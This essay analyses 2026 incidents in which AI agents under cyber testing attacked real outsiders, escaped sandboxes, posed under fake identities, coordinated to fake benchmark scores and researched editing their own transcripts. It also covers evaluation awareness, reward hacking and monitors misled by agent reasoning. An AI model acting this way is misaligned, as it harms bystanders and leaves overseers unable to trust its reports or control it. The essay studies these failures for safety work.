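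The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. If the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. If the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. This is some evidence against the idea that one more sentence in AISI's prompt would have prevented the myNetwork attack, because by the time the agent got to GitHub, that sentence would have been far behind it. (A rule in the original prompt may carry more weight than a reminder partway through, so the two aren't quite comparable.)

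Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it was authorised to be there. It assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers. Unsurprisingly, a record showing that the business had existed for years made no difference, since the model already believed the company was real. A banner prohibiting access cut its rate of engagement with the site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

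The task-driven reading fits Opus 4.7 well, because the model misunderstood its permission and mostly stopped once somebody corrected it. But it had very little reason to think it had permission. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack on a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. It raised the issue unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. A human tester who deleted a stranger's account and only afterwards wondered whether the stranger had agreed to the test would be in serious trouble, even if the mistake was sincere.

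The internal research model stopped by itself, which makes its behaviour look best, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It backed off every time if the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

Anthropic also changed the internal model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had broken and it gave a valid reason. The model then quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. I think this is the best evidence in the September assessment for blaming the test conditions. An agent that has no target and no way to stop will look for something else to do. The early Opus 4.6, which tried to give up eight times, also supports this explanation.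 AISI's published accounts don't mention a similar option to quit, and we don't know whether Mythos 5 would have used one, because Anthropic tested this on the internal model.

The same testing partner gave three models the same false statement about the internet, but different things stopped them. Opus 4.7 needed to be told that it had no permission. The internal model needed to notice that its target was real or to have a way out. Strong hints weren't enough for Mythos 5, which stopped only after a flat statement or a very recent reminder. The exercises differed as well as the models, so this is far from a controlled comparison, but the conditions alone don't easily explain the differences in behavior.

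Anthropic's training may partly explain why Mythos 5 went to extreme lengths to avoid failing. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises in which the task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned its reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so the company released that one. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. The exercises weren't the only difference between the versions, though, because the released one had also lost points in training for asking unnecessary questions.

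### OpenAI's two incidents

OpenAI's case at Irregular closely resembles the Opus 4.7 one. OpenAI reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, that a configuration mistake gave them access anyway, and that the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular has found no effects beyond the site's own data.

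Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs in the same testing environment. The OpenAI case and Anthropic's four therefore show what several models did when one company's test environment had a flaw, and are not five independent signs that models everywhere attack bystanders. The OpenAI case is the easiest to excuse on intent and scope, because the prompt said that nothing outside the test environment could be reached and the site had the target's name.

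The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, was much larger. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cyber test called ExploitGym, and they were supposed to work independently. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know this was happening.

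The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it. The attack grew out of this work. METR thinks the agents were looking more for information about how the scorer worked than for the answers.

This behaviour was task-driven in the sense that it was all aimed at getting a good score. But OpenAI presumably wanted to know whether the agents could do the exercises, and a faked score doesn't show that. The penetration tester who breaks into a software firm still gets into the bank, while these agents were more like a tester who forges the report. Some of them also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do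 that, so "it was only pursuing its task" fits this case less well than any of Anthropic's.

METR's account carries extra weight because it comes from outsiders: two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI chose the period they studied, and they could not examine what the agents later did to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

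### Deception, concealment and coordination

The table compares the cases. "None found" means that Anthropic looked and found nothing. "None reported" is weaker.

| Case | What the testers set up | Did agents break out? | Deception of people | Concealment | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Open internet; target networks listed | No | Yes, under several false identities | Yes, from outsiders | Some shared accounts and instructions |
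| Mythos 5 and PyPI | "No internet"; no scope stated | Used an accidental opening | Disguised malware, but no argument with anyone | None found | None found |
| Anthropic's other three cases | "No internet"; no scope stated | Used an accidental opening | None reported | None found | None found |
| OpenAI at Irregular | "No internet" | Used an accidental opening | None reported | None reported | None reported |
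| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents meant to work separately | Yes, out of their isolation from each other | Aimed at an automated scorer | Worked on faking and deleting transcripts | About 1,200 agents |

Mythos 5 had a better excuse in the PyPI case than in AISI's tests. In the PyPI case, it had been told in its prompt that it couldn't reach the internet, so it could reasonably guess at first that the internet it found was simulated. AISI's agents knew they had real internet access, and they had a list of target networks, which Anthropic's agents lacked. But the AISI agent tried the permitted routes before it turned to outsiders.

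Anthropic wrote in September that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents. In the AISI case, however, the agent only pretended to fix its malware, according to XenoSpectrum's account of Anthropic's October reading of the transcript. As far as anyone has reported, it hid this from outsiders but not from AISI.

The Hugging Face agents went further. METR found that they extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had captured the flag in the intended way. Investigators also rely on those transcripts. The agents wanted a score, but successful tampering would have damaged oversight just as much as if they had wanted to escape it.

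An agent can also mislead its overseers without trying to, so a finding of "no concealment" is less reassuring than it sounds. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the commands and results, it flagged about half.

The lack of coordination in Anthropic's cases may reflect the set-up more than the models. Each agent worked alone, and most had no other agents to find. One Opus 4.7 agent found user accounts that other AI agents had apparently created on the company's system, but Anthropic saw no attempt to work with those agents. Agents in AISI's tests could find material that other agents had left on the open internet, and some used it. Agents coordinated much more at Hugging Face, where one assigned jobs to the others and the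 group developed its own management rules, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

The AISI case stands apart for its sustained deception of particular people. The PyPI agent never dealt with anyone like Demir. No developer had to approve its package, and nobody is reported to have written to tell it that the package was malware. After PyPI took the package down, the agent started preparing another and was still working on it when the session timed out. We don't know what it would have said to someone who objected, so we can't conclude from the deception that Mythos 5 behaved worse in the AISI case.

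## Do other models do the same, and are newer ones better behaved?

If most models attack outsiders in a certain setting, the setting must be part of the cause, and if their rates differ widely under the same instructions, the model must be part of it too. The same reasoning would apply to a bank that gave eight penetration testers the same loosely worded contract. If only one of them broke into an outside software firm, the bank would want to know what was wrong with him, but if all eight did, it should probably rewrite the contract.

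AISI and Anthropic have both tested for this behaviour in simulations. Most models attacked at least occasionally, and Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the rest. The Anthropic models released after it behaved much better, but the two organisations don't fully agree on why.

### AISI's 100 scenarios

The attack on myNetwork happened in a single run, so AISI built a test that gives a model many chances to do something similar. Järviniemi and colleagues ran it on eight models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test works and looks more closely at GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.6 Sol.

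An automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios, each a hacking challenge with a named target and a list of networks in scope. The model starts with a compaction summary, like those in the July runs, of a long attempt that has failed so far. One published example lists about twenty dead ends on a single firmware server, including more than 2,000 malformed signatures. In the typical attack that Souly and colleagues describe, the summary's suggested next steps didn't mention a supply-chain attack. The model introduced the idea after matching a component of the target to a real open-source project with the same or a similar name.

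Another model, Opus 5, simulates the test environment through an auditing tool called Petri, and nothing reaches the internet. Opus 5 makes up the result of each command, so the model being tested seems to reach GitHub and deal with a maintainer there.

AISI divides an attack into five stages: researching a third party, building and testing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer, and trying to deliver malicious code. Only the last three affect anyone outside the exercise. The table shows each model's rate for the final stage and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

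| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
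| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once, so the July attack was not a one-off. Mythos 5 did so almost nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scenarios. The July figures were also higher for Mythos 5, but in these scenarios each model had hundreds of runs, and no agent could use accounts that another had left behind.

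GPT-5.6 Sol did not deceive anyone in July, but that may have been partly luck, since there were only 35 runs. In the simulation, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project in about one in 14 runs. It was still far more restrained than Mythos 5, and when it held back, it was mostly because the attack would be out of scope or harmful.

The two zeros in the table probably mean different things. Opus 5.5 never built an attack, and mostly reasoned that attacking would be wrong or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical difficulties, or expected to. A model that gives up because it can't open an email account may well carry on once it can. Järviniemi and colleagues think this might partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

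Some of the rates are also too low. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it filled its memory before reaching the turn limit. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but got as far as influencing a reviewer in only 6%. GPT-6 Astra often spent the end of a run failing to solve simulated CAPTCHAs.

These figures don't predict how often a model would attack strangers in ordinary use. AISI told the pipeline which kinds of scenario tend to produce this behaviour, and every run begins after a long series of failures. The test also covers only one kind of misconduct, so a model with a low rate could still misbehave in other ways.

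### One more sentence in the prompt

If the setting matters, clearer instructions should help, and they did for GPT-6 Astra. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which the model had misbehaved most often in early testing and added one sentence to the task: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

This supports the task-driven reading. Like AISI's July prompt, the published example scenario lists some permitted networks and some forbidden systems but doesn't mention any others. Most of the attacks disappeared when the prompt covered those too.

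However, GPT-6 Astra often considered scope in its reasoning, and it sometimes attacked even after concluding that the target was out of scope. It justified these attacks on the grounds that its payload was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden the attack, or that no other route was left. The extra sentence would have ruled out the second justification, so it may have worked less by giving the model new information than by removing an excuse.

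GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission, but it often accepted an automatic reply as consent. In 82% of runs on the same ten scenarios, it asked the operator at least once whether it could take a particular action. No human was there to reply, so it received the same automatic message each time, telling it to proceed to the next step using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

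The automatic message, which is the default in a widely used testing tool, is a flaw in the test conditions. A better reply would have been "no one is available, so don't do anything that needs approval." But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they wouldn't have received it.

### Telling other models that the maintainer was real

AISI used the edited summaries of the July run to study what a model does when it learns that its target is a real person with no connection to the test, which the 100 scenarios don't show. Mythos 5 kept attacking however many facts it was given. AISI also put other models in the same position, partway through the attack.

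Järviniemi and colleagues ran ten models 225 times each, with between zero and 16 edits, and excluded GPT-6 Astra from the count because it so often suspected it was in a simulation. The models continued the attack in 42% of the runs. If Mythos 5 did so in nearly all of its runs, the other nine must have averaged a little over a third. Models that stopped typically left the earlier attack in place, so the maintainer's coding assistant could still have read the bug report and its hidden instruction.

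The main comparison covers seven of these models. Six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Two are from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and four from Anthropic (Mythos 5, its successor Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the other models that attacked did so, they often didn't mention harm in their reasoning, and the same was true of Mythos 5.

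The gap between what models say and what they do depends partly on what they are asked. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, it found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but at most a slight one in GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Asking a model about harming a real person may itself prompt the worry. So the evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol attacks people it recognises as real is weaker than it is for Mythos 5.

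Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never carried an attack through in the 100 scenarios, but they often continued the one they inherited in this experiment. Part of the difference comes from how AISI counted attacks. It included preparation here, while the table above counts only attempts to deliver malicious code. The situations also differ. In the 100 scenarios, a model has to think of attacking an outsider and set everything up. In the edited July run, another model has already done so, and the plan is in what look like the tested model's own notes. The newer models seem better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one, which fits Anthropic's idea that an attack gathers "momentum".

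### Anthropic's replications

Anthropic built its own simulations of the summer's incidents, using an internal version of the same auditing tool. In one simulation, the model gets a misconfigured CTF whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system. In another simulation, the task is unrelated to hacking, but the model can't complete it without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

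| Claude model | Severe action in the CTF | Attempt to get out of the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is again far ahead in the CTF. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which almost never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, took a severe action in about a third of Anthropic's runs. Differences between the tests could explain this. Anthropic's measure is broader, since a fake identity is enough to count, and its tasks had no permitted solution. Its auditor, the model simulating the environment, also tried to draw out bad behaviour, which Anthropic says probably raised the rates.

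Whether the newer models are better behaved also depends on which older ones you compare them with. They do much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. In this test, Mythos 5 looks like a spike more than the high point of a steady trend. (The older models may have done less harm partly because they were less capable of it, which the figures don't show.)

In every run with a severe action, the model had decided that something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it thought the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors, much as it had in July. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached such conclusions less often, and when they did, they were less likely to take severe actions.

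The environment really was simulated. If a message from a supposed human reads like something a language model wrote, a model is reasoning well when it concludes that no human is there. Anthropic therefore can't say how much of the newer models' behaviour comes from biased reasoning and how much from correctly guessing that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also replayed transcripts of its real incidents up to just before the harmful step and had its models take the next step. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to the PyPI attack, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself about 23% of the time. But in the transcript where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while Mythos 5 declined about 38% of the time. The improvement in these replays is uneven, and a single next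 step is weak evidence of what a model would do over a whole day.

In the third replication, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the production models attacked, including Mythos 5. Mythos 5 can therefore be unusually willing to attack in one kind of hacking test and not attack at all in another.

### Better training, or better at noticing tests?

In a simulated test, a model that suspects its surroundings are fake may attack because nobody can get hurt, which makes it look worse than it is. But if it suspects that someone is testing its alignment, it may behave well for that reason and look better than it is.

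The first suspicion mainly affects GPT-6 Astra, which wrote in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the others in less than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may therefore be higher than it would be in a real test, so one can't confidently conclude that OpenAI's models are getting worse. Souly and colleagues still consider GPT-6 Astra's behaviour concerning. It often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had described as probably real. Its reasons for suspicion weren't always good. In one run it concluded that a 64-character string was fake because it had miscounted the length as 63.

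Simulation awareness can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked more than GPT-5.6 Sol, though. If suspecting a simulation had caused the difference, GPT-5.6 Sol should have attacked more, because it more often said that its results were fabricated.

The second suspicion is that evaluation awareness affected the newer Anthropic models' results. Mythos 5 rarely wrote that it might be in an alignment test, but its successors did so much more often and were better at identifying the test's purpose when AISI asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether later models attacked less than Mythos 5 because they were better aligned or because they were better at recognizing tests. After reading transcripts from the edited July run, the researchers think awareness may explain part of Opus 5.5's perfect record there, since models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack.

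Anthropic gives more credit to training. It scored its models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 scenarios, each run five times. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, so it could hardly have trained its models to do well on this measure.

The best evidence for the training explanation comes from an experiment on Mythos 5's training. Anthropic took a version from midway through reinforcement learning, which averaged about 5.2 on the same scale, and trained a copy of it with a wider range of alignment exercises. The copy ended up at about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both started from the same version, so the wider range of exercises probably explains the copy's lower score.

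Even this doesn't rule out evaluation awareness. Many of these exercises give the model an impossible task and reward it for accepting failure. A model could learn to respect obstacles, or just that an impossible task is usually a test of whether it respects them. Either would improve its score, but only the first would help the maintainer of a real project.

However, test awareness doesn't fully explain the newer models' behaviour. They took severe actions in a third of Anthropic's CTF runs and often continued the attack that AISI handed them, so they either missed many of the tests or noticed them and misbehaved anyway.

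Mythos 5's answers to AISI's later questions suggested that models don't write down everything they suspect. Looking only at runs in which a model shows no sign of suspicion may therefore not exclude every run in which it noticed a test.

OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company said that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

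The newer Claude models are better behaved in most of the published tests, and training is probably part of the reason, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement would remain in a situation that didn't resemble a test. The case against Mythos 5 doesn't depend on the answer, because the model attacked often while rarely mentioning an alignment test, and it had already done the same thing on the real internet.

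### Is an offensive task needed?

All of AISI's experiments used hacking challenges, in which a model is told to attack something. If models overreach only in such challenges, the problem mostly concerns people who run cyber tests. Irregular's March 2026 study suggests the problem is broader, because agents with ordinary assignments turned to cyber attacks when something blocked them. AISI's finding that all five models it tested cheated despite clear rules is less relevant here, because those were cyber tasks too.

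The right-hand column of the table above is more direct evidence. Anthropic set those tasks in general software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, and deploying and running software. Nobody asked the models to attack anything, but most of them often tried to get past the limits of their sandbox. Anthropic concludes that the behaviour isn't unique to cyber settings.

Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70% against 59%. Opus 4.6 is close behind Mythos 5, at 56%. Mythos 5 stands out sharply in the hacking scenario but hardly at all in the others. Its willingness to cross a technical boundary is fairly typical of earlier Claude models, but it seems unusual in how far it goes when its task is to attack.

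The choice of task can reverse the ranking of two models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software-security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In AISI's hacking scenarios, GPT-6 Astra behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagged cases in the simulation involved no malware or invented reviewers, but the behaviour is familiar. In one, GPT-6 Astra extracted a service's credentials and used them to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In another, it changed a deployment script to bypass a safeguard.

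That simulation produced fewer than two flags per thousand tasks, whereas severe actions were common in tests that AISI and Anthropic had designed to provoke them. Most ordinary tasks have a permitted solution. The situations that produce overreach seem to involve an obstacle that the model can't legitimately get past, and a model can face one without having an offensive role.

Anthropic's sandbox tests measured whether models crossed technical boundaries, not whether they lied to people by inventing colleagues or argued with anyone who caught them. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyber attack. The published experiments provide little evidence that models would keep deceiving a stranger in ordinary use, but they included little testing for this outside hacking.

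### What in training might cause it?

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find some possible contributors. It searched reinforcement learning transcripts for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In the largest group, about 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken the rule.

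The model excused itself by saying that nothing was real much less often, but those cases resemble the July attack more closely. They occurred mainly in tasks that used mock websites and applications. Some of these tasks were faulty and could not be solved, so the model tried workarounds such as guessing large numbers of passwords, making up data or resetting other people's accounts. Once, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and found only a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without permission might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox.

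Mythos 5 was right about the sandbox. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. This assumption is nearly always correct and harmless in training, but it can be badly wrong on the open internet. This would explain why Mythos 5 took the developers of myNetwork for "personas" instead of making some other excuse.

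It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the others, because the others presumably trained in simulations too. Mythos 5 used the excuse more often in training than most other recent models, but its use declined from about 0.65% of episodes in the affected families of tasks early on to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5's late figure was somewhat higher, at 0.21%, yet Opus 5 behaved far better.

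Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. Several older models, such as Opus 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's scale but took severe actions much less often in the simulated CTF. The scenarios differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that biased reasoning becomes dangerous mainly in combination with something else. Mythos 5's greater hacking skill is an obvious candidate. A weaker model may reason that a stranger's repository is an acceptable target but then fail to get past the sign-up page.

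Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave the sandbox. On this view, a model that learns in training that shortcuts are rewarded will also ignore boundaries elsewhere. Anthropic had deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. When Anthropic ran it on the simplified Hugging Face scenario, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. This is good evidence that such training can produce an attack on an outsider. But Mythos 5 never attacked in that scenario either, so it can't simply be another model like the variant.

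Training may also teach models to satisfy whatever grades their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studies this possibility. In a CTF, the grader checks only the flag, so a model that pursued only the grade would have no reason to spare a bystander. That would fit the July attack well, but it fits AISI's replays less well, because Mythos 5 carried on after writing in its notes that the attack wouldn't reach the flag.

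## What does each reading imply for testing, training and responsibility?

Suppose the penetration tester who broke into the software firm came from an agency, and the bank responds by writing a tighter contract and having someone watch him work. If the loose contract was the whole problem, that is enough, and the agency can safely send him to its next client. But if he does this sort of thing whenever a job gets difficult, the bank has protected only itself, and he is still a danger to the agency's next client, which may be less careful.

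On the task-driven reading, AISI bears most of the responsibility because it designed the test, and the remedy is clear scope, solvable tasks, restricted networks and live monitoring. On the misalignment reading, these measures limit what the model can do but don't correct the fault in it, so Anthropic must also change how it trains its models and decides whether to release them.

### Safer tests

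AISI announced changes when it disclosed the incident. It is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should have caught the faulty prompt. AISI adds that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Two months later, on 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

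Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them under new rules, which it asks every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow. By default, each evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, and the testing organisation checks this beforehand. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the organisation first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The organisation also has the model try to escape from the sandbox before the test begins. The model is told to stop and report if it escapes, but people supervise it closely in case it doesn't follow that instruction.

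Under Anthropic's rules, partners should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that the internet it has found is fake, as happened in Anthropic's own incidents. The rules also require the prompt to state permitted actions as well as targets, which would have filled the gap in AISI's prompt.

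As of 4 August, OpenAI had promised a review but no specific rules. It said the review would cover how it identifies risky evaluations, how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how testers notify it of incidents. AISI had detected the activity on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other labs to work on shared practices.

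Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of internet access in pre-deployment tests. Shared standards make sense because labs share evaluators, and one misconfigured environment at Irregular led to incidents involving several developers' models.

Only some of these steps depend on the task-driven reading. A clearer prompt helps if the agent misunderstood its limits, but a network block works whatever the agent's goals, and the case for it is stronger under the misalignment reading. The table also includes two changes to how developers train and assess models.

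| Change | Reading it presupposes | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scope in the prompt | Task-driven | The agent respects limits once it knows them |
| Solvable tasks | Task-driven | Blocked routes push agents outside the range |
| No internet by default | Neither | The sandbox holds |
| Live monitoring | Neither | The monitor recognises overreach even when the agent explains it away |
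| Repaired training tasks | Misalignment | Flawed training produced the fault |
| New tests before release | Misalignment | The fault shows up in a test |

Stating the scope more clearly helps, but in most of the runs with the faulty instructions, Mythos 5 attacked a network that its prompt expressly prohibited. The network controls are therefore needed as well as the rules on wording.

### Changing the model

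Anthropic thinks that flawed training environments, where a model can pass a task by cheating or can't pass it any other way, contribute disproportionately to misalignment. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It reinstated them only after they were fixed. It paused the riskier environments again after the July incidents, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

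Mythos 5 came out in June, after the April freeze, yet it behaved worse in the follow-up tests than the models before it. This casts some doubt on the theory that cleaning up training solves the problem. The model may have learned the behavior before the freeze, or too many flawed tasks may have gone undetected. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. It suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to the ones that happened. Both could be true, but outsiders can't check either without access to the training records.

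Anthropic also changed its pre-release tests, which hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It has now added a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise of this kind.

A new test changes release decisions only if a bad enough result can delay a release. UK AISI ran its simulated supply-chain test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release and found more attack activity than in earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI still released it. This may have been reasonable, since the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation may have led it to attack more. But a developer can say this about almost any bad result in a simulation, and will sometimes be right, so it would help to decide beforehand what result would delay a release.

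The two readings also bear on who should have Mythos 5. AISI stressed that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, but iTnews reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into Fable 5. This is acceptable on the task-driven reading if the organisations define their tasks well, whereas on the misalignment reading they are in something like AISI's position in July and need similar protection. At the end of August, Anthropic was preparing a set of practices for these organisations.

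Anthropic also concludes from the incidents that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development. The task-driven reading does not support this, because evaluators can seal their test environments without anyone slowing development. The argument for coordination depends on alignment being hard to get right and on mistakes becoming more dangerous as models improve.

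### Why AISI and Anthropic want both

In October, AISI called its new protections essential because a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It also studied alignment because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks outside AISI's environments. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but it also wants Claude to behave well when other protections fail.

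Before the summer, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and a mistake in that configuration was enough to let its models out.

Testers can cut an agent off from the outside world because nothing there depends on its work. An agent that deals with a company's suppliers would be useless if it couldn't contact strangers, so its own restraint has to prevent some of what a network block prevents in a test. But nobody can yet show that a model has enough restraint to be tested without the block, because the newer models' better scores may come partly from recognising tests.

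The two kinds of remedy can also conflict. If evaluators seal their tests more tightly, they will rely more on simulation, and a model that dismisses its targets as simulated will usually be right. The July transcripts are valuable evidence partly because the targets were real, and no responsible tester would collect such evidence again on purpose. AISI hopes to keep its cyber ranges realistic while restricting them, but GPT-6 Astra's frequent suspicions suggest this is difficult.

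### When the monitor believes the agent

People can't read everything that agents write. When Anthropic widened its search for past incidents, it covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. In routine monitoring, too, one language model reads another's transcript and decides whether to alert a person.

A monitor like this can often read the agent's reasoning as well as its commands. This helps a lot if the agent writes down that it is about to invent a second reviewer. But the agent's justifications can also mislead the monitor. If the agent has wrongly concluded that its target is simulated, the transcript will describe a real attack as a harmless exercise. Similarly, a supervisor who reads only the penetration tester's log will wrongly believe that the software firm was part of the exercise, because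 the tester wrote that down, possibly in good faith.

Similarly, Mythos 5's attack on PyPI would have got past Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read transcripts after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one that worries Anthropic most. They missed it because of the same biased reasoning that makes it worrying.

Models sometimes suspect they are in a simulation during ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% of cases in the company's internal use of a model. Most of these suspicions are presumably harmless, so a monitor that flagged every one would soon overwhelm the people reviewing its alerts, but ignoring them all would mean missing attacks like the one on PyPI.

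Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor helps, as Anthropic found when it showed a monitor only the commands and results, but it also removes useful evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues say the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the July incident. Running one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't would avoid having to choose, but it would cost somewhat more and produce more false alarms.

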